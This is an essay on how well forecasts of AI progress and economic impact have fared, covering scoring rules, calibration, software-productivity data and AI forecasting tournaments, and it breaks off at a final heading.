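The leaders of AI companies have mostly predicted progress too early. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unofficial scorecard of prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four wrong, including three from company leaders. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. The one correct prediction was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters of 2022 had thought very unlikely. The ledger deliberately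 collects the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about company leaders' forecasts in general.

Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that someone who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. His view is compatible with the ledger, which applies fixed deadlines. Altman's forecast shows how the two assessments can differ. AI agents struggled to find many users in the middle of 2025, but by April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues could write that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity." A company that had dismissed staff in January 2025 because agents were coming would have suffered for a year, while one that had ignored Altman because the panel expected slower progress would have been unprepared the year after.

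Company leaders benefit from bold predictions, which attract investors and staff, but they also see models before the public does. It is unclear from their record how much each influence shaped their forecasts. A leader who always says "soon" will look perceptive whenever progress is fast, as it has been for almost all of the time since 2022. The superforecasters were unlucky with AI, where their caution made their forecasts less accurate, but caution served them better on hydrogen and carbon capture, where the optimists also had inside knowledge.

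It is too early to judge the leaders' most important prediction, which Murphy and colleagues summarise as human-level or superhuman AI at some point between 2026 and 2029. In 2025 the average expert on their panel gave only a 23% chance to the closest scenario, "rapid" progress by 2030, and a 28% chance to one in which AI barely improved on its 2025 abilities.

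## Why can a forecast of ability be right and a forecast of impact wrong?

The "rapid" and "slow" scenarios that the expert panel judged describe only what AI can do. Murphy and colleagues told panellists to leave adoption aside, because regulation, social norms or slow integration could stop people from using abilities that AI has. A forecast of impact has to include adoption and several other things that can go wrong after the technology works.

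### Five steps from a working model to a changed economy

If a model can write an insurance company's replies to customers' letters, several other things must happen before it has a measurable economic impact. The model has to be reliable enough that checking a draft takes less time than writing one. Somebody then has to turn it into a usable product, and the clerks who answer the letters have to adopt it. The company also has to reorganise the work, because if a manager still reads every letter before it goes out, faster drafting only means that more letters wait for the manager. Finally, the gain has to appear in measured output. If the clerks use the saved time to write kinder letters and the company's prices stay the same, customers benefit but the economic statistics hardly change.

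Some invented numbers show how the uncertainty builds up. Suppose a forecaster knows that a model can do the tasks that fill 40% of working hours. For each step, the forecaster guesses what share of the possible gain will remain, and is 90% sure the guess is within a factor of 1.5 of the true share.

| Step | Central guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the results are good enough to use | 50% | 33–75% |
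| Product: somebody sells a suitable tool | 60% | 40–90% |
| Adoption: workers use it | 50% | 33–75% |
| Reorganised work: the employer really saves the time | 40% | 27–60% |
| Measured output: the saved time produces something that statisticians count | 50% | 33–75% |

Multiplying the five guesses together, and then by 40%, gives a gain in output of about 1.2%. If the errors at the five steps are independent, the 90% range for the gain runs from roughly 0.5% to 3%. The top of that range is six times the bottom, compared with 2.25 times at each step. But the errors may go in the same direction, since a more reliable model is easier to build products around and more attractive to workers. If the true values at all five steps were at the bottom of their ranges, the gain would be 0.16%, and if they were all at the top, it would be 9%.

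This forecaster was right about ability. If the 40% had also been uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the range would have been only slightly wider, from 0.4% to 3.2%. Knowing exactly what a model can do therefore removes little of the uncertainty about its effects.

### An old ability in a better package

ChatGPT's success came largely from turning the model into a product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI, before ChatGPT, fine-tuned GPT-3 to do what users asked. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. They preferred a tuned model of GPT-3's size to the original in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when the original had worked examples in its prompt. So skilled users could already get some of the benefit by writing better prompts,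 and tuning made it available to everyone else.

John Schulman, who helped build ChatGPT, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that its raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of earlier models, and that it was just "more accessible and usable." Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sold to developers were "fundamentally the same technology," perhaps with a small difference in training.

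Both were comparing ChatGPT with OpenAI's other recent models. Easier access explains only part of the difference between GPT-3's reception and ChatGPT's, because the underlying model had also improved since 2020. But it does explain why a forecaster who watched only benchmarks would have expected nothing special in November 2022.

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, according to an employee's account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023). The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. OpenAI built the model, so its employees' ignorance of the model's abilities is an unlikely reason for guesses that were too low by at least a factor of ten.

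### What the Stanford workshop expected

The researchers who discussed GPT-3 at Stanford in October 2020 were more cautious. Their summary, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, contains one numerical forecast, which is that a developer might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results. It gives no numbers or dates for effects on jobs or for disinformation, so nobody can score those parts as forecasts.

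The participants could not say what would happen to employment, and mostly discussed which jobs language models *should* take over. They noted that some work with text, such as creative writing, is enjoyable, while other work, such as removing violent posts from websites, often traumatises the people who do it. One participant thought that leaving the choice to companies would probably have bad consequences.

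Economists with years of data still disagree about AI's effect on employment. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence up to early 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not clearly connected to whether employers had adopted AI. Other researchers found little change in the overall mix of occupations.

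The workshop's caution about total employment was therefore reasonable. But the participants sorted jobs by how pleasant the work was. If AI did cause the American decline, that was the wrong feature, because the effect so far seems to depend on how experienced the worker is.

Participants disagreed about the cost of machine-written disinformation. One pointed out that photo-editing software had caused similar fears. Some thought people might still be cheaper than machines for writing propaganda, others thought machines would be far cheaper, and everyone agreed that somebody should measure the cost. Kokotajlo's forecast of widespread AI propaganda by 2024 turned out much too high, which is weak evidence for the sceptics. But a false story also has to reach people and persuade them before it has any effect, and cheaper text may not help much with either.

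The participants also expected language models to change how students write essays and how teachers assess them, which happened soon after ChatGPT appeared. This was easier to forecast because few steps remained between the ability and its impact. GPT-3 could already write a passable essay, and students could use one without waiting for a company to reorganise anything.

### Revenue came early and growth did not

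Forecasts of revenue are easier to score. In December 2024 Ajeya Cotra registered forecasts for the end of 2025. She was somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks but much too pessimistic about revenue. She expected revenue to reach an annual rate of $17 billion by December 2025, and it reached about $30.5 billion.

Part of that error may have come from bad data. The survey's organisers had told her that revenue was $4.5 billion at the end of 2024, but a friend of hers later put it at $6.4 billion. The same growth rate applied to the higher figure would have given a forecast of about $24 billion, only a fifth too low.

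The next table adds forecasts that Todd collected, bets by OpenAI's staff, and a target reported in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Revenue figures are annualized.

| Subject | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in the first week | OpenAI staff, highest guess | 100,000 | 1 million in five days |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
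| AI companies' revenue, December 2025 | Cotra | $17 billion | $30.5 billion |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| One billion OpenAI users | OpenAI's target | Early 2026 | July 2026 |
| Large effects on growth and employment by late 2026 | Most forecasters | None | None |

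OpenAI missed its target for users, partly because of competition, in a year when AI revenue exceeded nearly everyone's forecasts. Both could happen because people were paying more. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by a third, from 900 million in February 2026 to more than 1.2 billion by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Over the same period, paying users rose from about 59 million, counting businesses' staff, to more than 100 million. A revenue estimate based only on the number of users would have been too low.

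AI revenue can grow quickly without visibly affecting the economy. Revenue of $100 billion is only about a third of one percent of America's yearly output, and some of it comes from customers in other countries. Companies also pay for AI before they have worked out how to use it well, so revenue can rise several years before output does.

Most forecasters got growth and employment right, although it is usually safe to predict that such large quantities will change little over a year or two. Riskier forecasts can't be judged yet. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years, which could still happen as late as 2030. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high.

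### Where the programmers' extra work went

Software is the best place to see gains shrink from one stage of work to the next, because programmers leave a record of each stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

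| Stage | Amount compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Someone who correctly predicted the rise in commits, and assumed that finished software would increase as much, would have overestimated the growth in releases sixfold.

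Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links. People still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release, and these jobs limit the final output. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If X is the amount of code, H is the human effort spent on the next stage, and both matter equally (a simplification), that elasticity gives

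output = (½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26%, and even an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output. Once code is plentiful, a better code-writing model is therefore almost useless until a person or another AI speeds up the reviewing.

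Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen sharply since mid-2025 in two of them and slightly in a third. But total use of new apps had not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need time to find the good ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

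The results could be skewed because programmers choose when to adopt a tool, and they might do so just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to ordinary coding tools. Counting releases would also miss any increase in the number of improvements in each release. And the data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more.

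Earlier tools had smaller effects. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. But Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* puts the productivity gain by the end of 2024 at just 3.6%, all of it among experienced programmers. Beginners used AI for more of their code but hardly benefited.

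### Why economists disagree

If ability were the main uncertainty, people who agreed about what future AI could do would mostly agree about its effects. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the American economy. Participants gave an overall forecast first, then one that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

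The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Even so, the median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual economic growth, compared with the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run. After ten years, the extra half a percentage point would make the economy about 5% larger. That is a lot of money, but annual growth varies so much that the increase would take a long time to confirm.

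In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists who assumed this scenario predicted economic growth of 3.5% and expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. All the experts together attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. These are large changes, but America has had similar rates of growth and workforce participation before.

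Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run was over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less was over how quickly AI would improve. Benchmark results can't settle that dispute. Economists' models differ just as much. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate between 0.5 and 1.3 points, the top of which is almost 19 times Acemoglu's figure.

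### The Technological Richter Scale

Growth and jobs also leave out much of what people mean by impact. The expert panel uses a broader measure, the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver invented for his book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is logarithmic, so each level has about ten times the impact of the one below, and fewer technologies reach the higher levels. The blogger thezvi quotes Silver's examples in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

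| Level | Technology of the ... | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | year | Post-it notes, video recorders |
| 7 | decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | millennium | The printing press, agriculture |
| 10 | epoch | AI taking humanity's dominant position |

The panel forecast AI's level in 2040, first in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. The share of these experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Large increases were not widespread, since about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer and 11% moved down by more than one.

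An average level can be misleading on a logarithmic scale. In 2026 the experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. If each level means ten times the impact of the one below, level 10 accounts for about 80% of the expected impact. Two people who both answer "about 8" can therefore expect very different amounts of change if one gives level 10 a higher probability than the other.

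Murphy and colleagues told the panel that they would never settle this question because it is "inherently subjective." However, they plan to settle their question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by asking the panel in December 2030 which scenario best matches events. A panel in 2040, perhaps including people who have not yet joined the field, could vote on AI's level in the same way.

Comparing technologies in pairs would make the vote easier, because judges wouldn't have to agree on a unit of impact. thezvi disagreed with Silver's view that blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, belongs at level 7, and ran polls comparing it with inventions Silver had placed at level 6, which blockchain lost badly. Judges in 2040 could likewise say whether AI had changed society more than credit cards, the internet or the printing press, and its rank would determine its level.

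The rule would also need to specify which effects count. thezvi thought level 8 was "already baked in" even without major improvements to the AI of the time, because people would spend years finding uses for it. A judge who counted only the effects so far would have rated AI lower. Such differences in interpretation can ruin a question that looks clear. Murphy and colleagues had to discard one about AI teaching tools in schools because forecasters had understood it in opposite ways.

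### Is Amara's saying true?

The first half of Amara's saying, that we overestimate technologies in the short run, fits these forecasts poorly. Most of the wrong forecasts of users, use at work and revenue were too low. Superforecasters guessed too low, while the overestimates came mainly from enthusiasts and companies, such as the blogger who expected AGI within three years and OpenAI, which set too high a target for users.

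The second half, about the long run, can't be tested yet, because GPT-3 is only six years old. Past technologies suggest how long the wait might be. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found in 2010 that countries had adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, though newer ones spread faster. Karger and colleagues cite this study as evidence that even the most powerful technologies can take decades to reshape an economy.

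In 1990, the economic historian Paul David explained why factories took so long to benefit from electric motors. New York's first central power station opened in 1882, but in 1900 motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until around 1920. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and left everything else alone. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the whole factory around the flow of work. That often meant waiting until an old building was worth replacing.

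AI has moved through the early steps much faster than electricity did. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year, and people could try it without rebuilding a factory. The later steps look more like electricity's, since programmers who produce 17 times as much code still send it through much the same review process. AI might shorten this stage too, if it learns to review code.

In 1888, six years after the power station opened, nobody could have found electricity's effect in national output figures. Someone who expected electricity to transform industry and someone who expected it only to light a few streets would both have predicted this, so it couldn't show which of them was right. The lack of a visible effect on growth in 2026 is similarly poor evidence about how large AI's effect will be by 2050.

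## What does calibration practice suggest for technology forecasts?

People who practise calibration assign probabilities to dated events, score each forecast once the outcome is known, and compare the scores. The two forecasters of electricity in 1888 would have been easier to compare if each had given probabilities for specific outcomes in 1900 and 1920.

### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability, f, and the result, x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

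Brier score = (f − x)²

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(f) if the event happens, −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't

Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.01 and a logarithmic score of 0.11. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.81 and 2.30. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and 0.69 whether or not the event happens.

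Statisticians call both rules proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that some intuitively appealing rules, such as the absolute difference between f and x, don't have this property. Someone who believes 70% can expect a difference of 0.42 by saying so, but only 0.30 by claiming to be certain, so this rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier rule, the same person does better by stating 70%, with an expected score of 0.21 rather than 0.30.

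Suppose three people answered the same six questions at the end of August 2020. One dismissed GPT-3 and answered 5% to every question, while an enthusiast answered 95% to all of them. The third, the spreader, distributed the probability over different dates.

| Question | Dismisser | Enthusiast | Spreader | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company releases a model with 100 times GPT-3's training computation by the end of 2021 | 5% | 95% | 20% | No |
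| The same by the end of 2023 | 5% | 95% | 50% | Yes |
| A program that writes text on request has 100 million weekly users by the end of 2021 | 5% | 95% | 2% | No |
| The same by the end of 2023 | 5% | 95% | 15% | Yes |
| AI can do any job that people do on a computer by the end of 2023 | 5% | 95% | 3% | No |
| A language model gets all six of Marcus and Davis's published prompts right by the end of 2023 | 5% | 95% | 60% | Yes |

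| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisser | 0.45 | 1.52 |
| Enthusiast | 0.45 | 1.52 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Spreader | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The dismisser and the enthusiast tie because half of the events happened. The dismisser would have scored very well on the two questions about 2021 alone, and the enthusiast would have won easily on the four about 2023. Neither distinguished between the dates, so the choice of questions would have determined the winner. The spreader did better than both despite giving ChatGPT's success a probability of only 15%. But it is easy to invent a good forecaster afterwards, and this one's score is no evidence that the questions were easy in 2020.

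The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. If the dismisser had said 1% instead of 5%, the Brier score for each event that happened would have risen from 0.90 to 0.98, and the logarithmic score from 3.0 to 4.6. At 0%, the Brier score is 1 and the logarithmic score is infinite, so if even one event that a forecaster called impossible happens, their average logarithmic score becomes infinite. The logarithmic rule suits decisions where being caught unprepared would be a disaster. For everyday record-keeping, the Brier score is easier to calculate and penalizes such misses less.

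### Calibrated but uninformative

The person who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated on these six questions, since three of the events happened. But the forecasts are useless for planning because they don't indicate which three would happen. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* makes the same point with a fair coin, where anyone can be well calibrated by predicting heads with 50% confidence.

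It helps to split the average Brier score into parts:

average Brier score = miscalibration + uncertainty − discrimination

To calculate them, group the forecasts by their stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events in that group happened. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened, so it depends on the questions and not on the forecaster. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and b. It is large when a forecaster gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. (Statisticians usually call it resolution, but in technology forecasting that word more often means settling a question.)

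Someone who always says 50% has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so their score is just the 0.25 from uncertainty. The dismisser and the enthusiast also have no discrimination, because each gave a single probability to everything, but their miscalibration adds 0.20 to their scores.

Experts on a subject may have an advantage mainly in discrimination. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. Specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057, where lower is better. The two groups were almost equally well calibrated, but the specialists' discrimination was twice as high (0.046 compared with 0.023). Nearly all of the difference in scores therefore came from discrimination,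 which a calibration test doesn't measure.

### One forecast from mid-2020, step by step

The spreader's worst answer was a 15% chance that a text-writing program would have 100 million weekly users by the end of 2023. A careful person could have arrived at that estimate using only what people knew in the summer of 2020.

A forecaster should first write a question that somebody can settle, such as "When will a company first state publicly that at least 100 million people a week use its program for writing text on request?" "Language models will soon be everywhere" is too vague. The forecaster should add that registered accounts don't count, and neither do search engines or phone keyboards that suggest the next word. Otherwise an enthusiast could argue that the event had happened before 2020, while a sceptic could argue that it hadn't happened at all. A named judge can decide any remaining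 doubtful cases.

The forecaster then considers a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened. Most software never gets near 100 million weekly users, so the forecaster might reserve a 25% chance for "after 2050 or never". The base rate alone would suggest a higher chance, but GPT-3 had already attracted far more attention than most software does. Among the successes, Facebook took about four and a half years from its launch to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took about two and a half. People also tend to ask about things that don't happen. Rethink Priorities cites a figure that only about 29% of the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus had come out "yes" by late 2019.

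Some evidence suggests that starting from base rates helps. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports on a Metaculus survey of people who had entered AI programs in its autumn 2025 tournament. Among the top 15 winners, 40% had their programs calculate base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower-ranked winners. This is only a correlation in a small survey, and the top winners may have done many other things well.

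The forecaster also needs a trend. The best one available for usefulness was Branwen's estimate of the share of fiction samples worth showing to anybody, which rose from 1% for GPT-2 to 20% for GPT-3, released 15 months later. The odds of a good sample therefore rose about 25-fold, and another rise of the same size would make about 86% of samples good. That would happen in August 2021 at the same pace, or in early 2024 at a third of the pace. Instagram took two and a half years to reach 100 million users, and Facebook took four and a half. Adding Instagram's time to the earlier date gives early 2024 for 100 million users, and adding Facebook's to the later date gives the middle of 2028. This rough calculation is based on one writer's taste and a single change, so the forecast should cover a much wider range of dates.

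The forecaster can now give quantiles, the dates by which the event has a stated chance of having happened.

| Chance that it has happened | Date |
|---|---|
| 2% | End of 2021 |
| 8% | End of 2022 |
| 10% | Spring 2023 |
| 15% | End of 2023 |
| 25% | End of 2025 |
| 50% | End of 2028 |
| 75% | 2050 |

A forecaster who just said "2028" would have left out the one-in-seven chance that the predicted event would happen by the end of 2023, which a school system might have wanted to prepare for, and the one-in-four chance that it wouldn't happen by 2050, which an investor would have wanted to know about.

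Questions that resolve sooner can serve as checkpoints. One might be whether, by the end of 2021, Branwen would find at least half of a new model's samples worth showing. Suppose the forecaster gives this a 30% chance. If it happens, the chance of 100 million weekly users by the end of 2023 rises from 15% to 35%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 6.4%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two figures must average to the original forecast, and they do (0.30 × 35% + 0.70 × 6.4% ≈ 15%). A checkpoint isn't useful if the forecaster can't say how its answer would change the main forecast. A second checkpoint, such as the first report of 10 million weekly users, should measure use, because a model can improve a great deal without anybody building a good product.

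Next, the forecaster should ask other people and combine their answers. Averaging the dismisser's 5% and the enthusiast's 95% gives 50% on every question, which cuts their Brier score from 0.45 to 0.25. Averaging removes the confident errors but adds no knowledge about dates, so the group also needs people who know different things, such as someone who has used GPT-3 for a month and someone who has sold software to schools.

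A group's accuracy also depends on who is in it. In a spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, Metaculus (2026) found that the best single program scored −4.51 against a team of professional human forecasters, where zero means equal accuracy. Teams of two to ten of the best programs scored around −2, but teams of 30 or more did clearly worse because most of the added programs were weaker.

The forecaster should also fix the dates for revision, say every January. Without fixed dates, people tend to revise after an impressive demonstration and forget to after a quiet year, though a quiet year is evidence too. If nobody has announced 100 million weekly users by the end of 2022 and there is no other news, the chance that somebody will by the end of 2023 falls from 15% to (15 − 8)/(100 − 8), or just under 8%. In fact, OpenAI had just released ChatGPT, so the January 2023 revision should have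 raised the figure well above 15%.

Finally, the forecaster has to keep a record of the forecasts and leave the original numbers in place, as Brooks does on his scorecard. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 are a good example. She gives a median and the 20th and 80th percentiles for several quantities. For AI companies' annualized revenue, her median is $110 billion and her range is $60 billion to $300 billion. She also lists five tasks that she expects AI to manage by then and five that she doesn't. She is about 80% confident in each prediction, so she expects to get about four out of five right in each list.

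OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, which was after the 2020 forecast's 10% date, and so within its open-ended range, but much earlier than its median. If the ends of 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025 are scored as four separate questions, the forecast would have had an average Brier score of 0.32. That is better than the 0.45 from answering 5% every time or 95% every time, but worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Following every step would not have produced a good forecast of ChatGPT's success, but it would have given a planner in 2020 a reason to spend a little on preparing for it, and a date in January 2023 to reconsider.

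### Does accuracy fall with distance?

In the largest public records, long-range forecasts are hardly less accurate than short-range ones, although accuracy should fall with time. In 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for Rethink Priorities, analysed about 47,500 predictions on PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record forecasts.

| Time until the result | Predictions | Average Brier score |
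|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

The longest forecasts have the best scores, but on Metaculus, Dillon found that scores worsened slightly, from 0.151 for forecasts of under a year to 0.169 at the longest horizons. The pseudonymous blogger niplav had already studied both sites in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* and found almost no overall correlation between how far ahead forecasts looked and how accurate they were on either.

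The likely explanation is that people ask different questions about the distant future. Suppose that forecasts on easy questions get a Brier score of 0.05 at short range and 0.08 at long range, and forecasts on hard ones get 0.20 and 0.24. If four-fifths of the short-range questions are hard and four-fifths of the long-range ones are easy, the average scores are 0.17 at short range and 0.11 at long range. Accuracy appears to improve at longer range, although it gets worse for both kinds of question.

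When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, which keeps the difficulty constant, the later ones were generally more accurate, as expected. Gneiting and Raftery's general rule is that scores are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same set of situations. The same caution applies to comparing AI forecasters with election forecasters.

niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guesses. Across all forecasts, the answer ranged from one day to 18 years depending on the website and the type of curve. One average for forecasts on the same question came to about 10²¹ years, far longer than the age of the universe. The data clearly don't contain an answer.

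Dillon found that events consistently happened less often than forecasters expected, especially at longer horizons. He fitted a rough correction that would lower a 60% forecast more than five years ahead to about 41%, though he advised against taking it too seriously. Such corrections work only if the new questions resemble the old ones, and this one would have worked badly for AI. Superforecasters gave the MATH result, which happened, a 9.3% chance, and his correction for forecasts of one to three years would have lowered that to less than zero.

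Tetlock and colleagues provide rare evidence about forecasts made 25 years ahead. Specialists on nuclear weapons beat a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known at the time. On changes to national borders, specialists did no better than other forecasters, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. So some subjects allow useful forecasts decades ahead, but knowing a subject well isn't always enough.

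But the nuclear result is based on 15 specialists and only three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, whereas a technology that has only just reached the prototype stage is likely to change quickly.

### How little ten results reveal

A forecaster who follows all these steps still has to wait for results, and a few results are only weak evidence of calibration. Suppose one person's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time and another's only 70% of the time. The second person's ranges miss three times as often, but with ten settled forecasts, that person still has about a 15% chance of getting nine or ten right.

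| Settled forecasts | Pass mark | Chance that the good forecaster passes | Chance that the poor one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 74% | 15% |
| 20 | 17 | 87% | 11% |
| 50 | 41 | 98% | 4% |

A good forecaster judged on only ten forecasts fails about a quarter of the time. Telling a good forecaster from a poor one with much confidence takes around 50 forecasts, and hardly anybody has 50 ten-year technology forecasts that have been settled.

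The table also assumes that the results are independent, but forecasts about one technology tend to succeed or fail together, as Kokotajlo's technical predictions did. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent results a set of n correlated ones is worth, where ρ is the average correlation between them:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between forecasts is 0.2, fifty of them provide less information than five independent forecasts, and adding more can never raise the total above five. Adding questions about other technologies therefore improves the test more than adding another 20 about AI. Some correlation would remain, because some events affect nearly everything. Dillon expected the pandemic to have affected many forecasts made in 2015, whatever their subject.

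Forecasters can build a large track record quickly only by answering questions that resolve soon, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to long-range forecasts. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, considers excellent forecasters an "imperfect fit for long-term questions." In the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy had almost no connection with their long-run views. Dillon points out that a person could make hundreds of ten-year forecasts today but would learn nothing from them for ten years, and might then need another ten to discover that they had learned the wrong lesson.

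In a discussion of Open Philanthropy's review, one reader was more hopeful. The reader agreed that long-range forecasts should be less informative, but saw no reason for calibration to be much worse, since forecasters who know less can move their probabilities closer to the base rate. Some possible causes of bad calibration can also be tested quickly. For example, to test whether calibration suffers because people don't try hard when the answer is 20 years away, researchers could ask short-term questions with equally weak incentives and measure the calibration of the answers.

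This is a sensible plan for testing effort, but it helps less with a technology that has no settled base rate, where forecasters can't tell how much they are missing. The machine-learning researchers who trusted their theory before the recent boom were in this position.

### AI forecasters

AI programs can answer far more questions than people can, and on short-term questions they are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters. Metaculus has compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI programs in six tournaments since 2024. The programs trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on December 1 that they trailed by 0.26 in the summer tournament.

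The last gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. Individually, they still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 from a different set of questions. Its comparison is less direct, because the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. In late 2025, the institute had extrapolated the trend to forecast parity in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The July result came about four months before the central date and well inside the range, which is decent for a trend forecast with a realistic error bar.

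These tests barely measure long-range forecasting skill. The spring questions settled between January and May, and typical ones were about how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. The standard instructions for Metaculus's own programs say good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most questions that settle within a few months, but it was not for the questions about AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament.

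Asking AI forecasting programs in 2026 to forecast 2020 from what people knew in 2000 isn't a fair test, because their training data includes what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcomes. Their Brier scores differed by 52% from those of models that really didn't know. A fair test would need either a model trained only on old text or a 20-year wait.

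AI forecasters could still help with the steps above. They can answer hundreds of checkpoint questions every week at little cost and revise their forecasts on schedule. But if many of them use similar models, their errors will be similar too, and averaging their forecasts will help less than averaging the same number of independent ones.

### Should anyone give probabilities for 2050?

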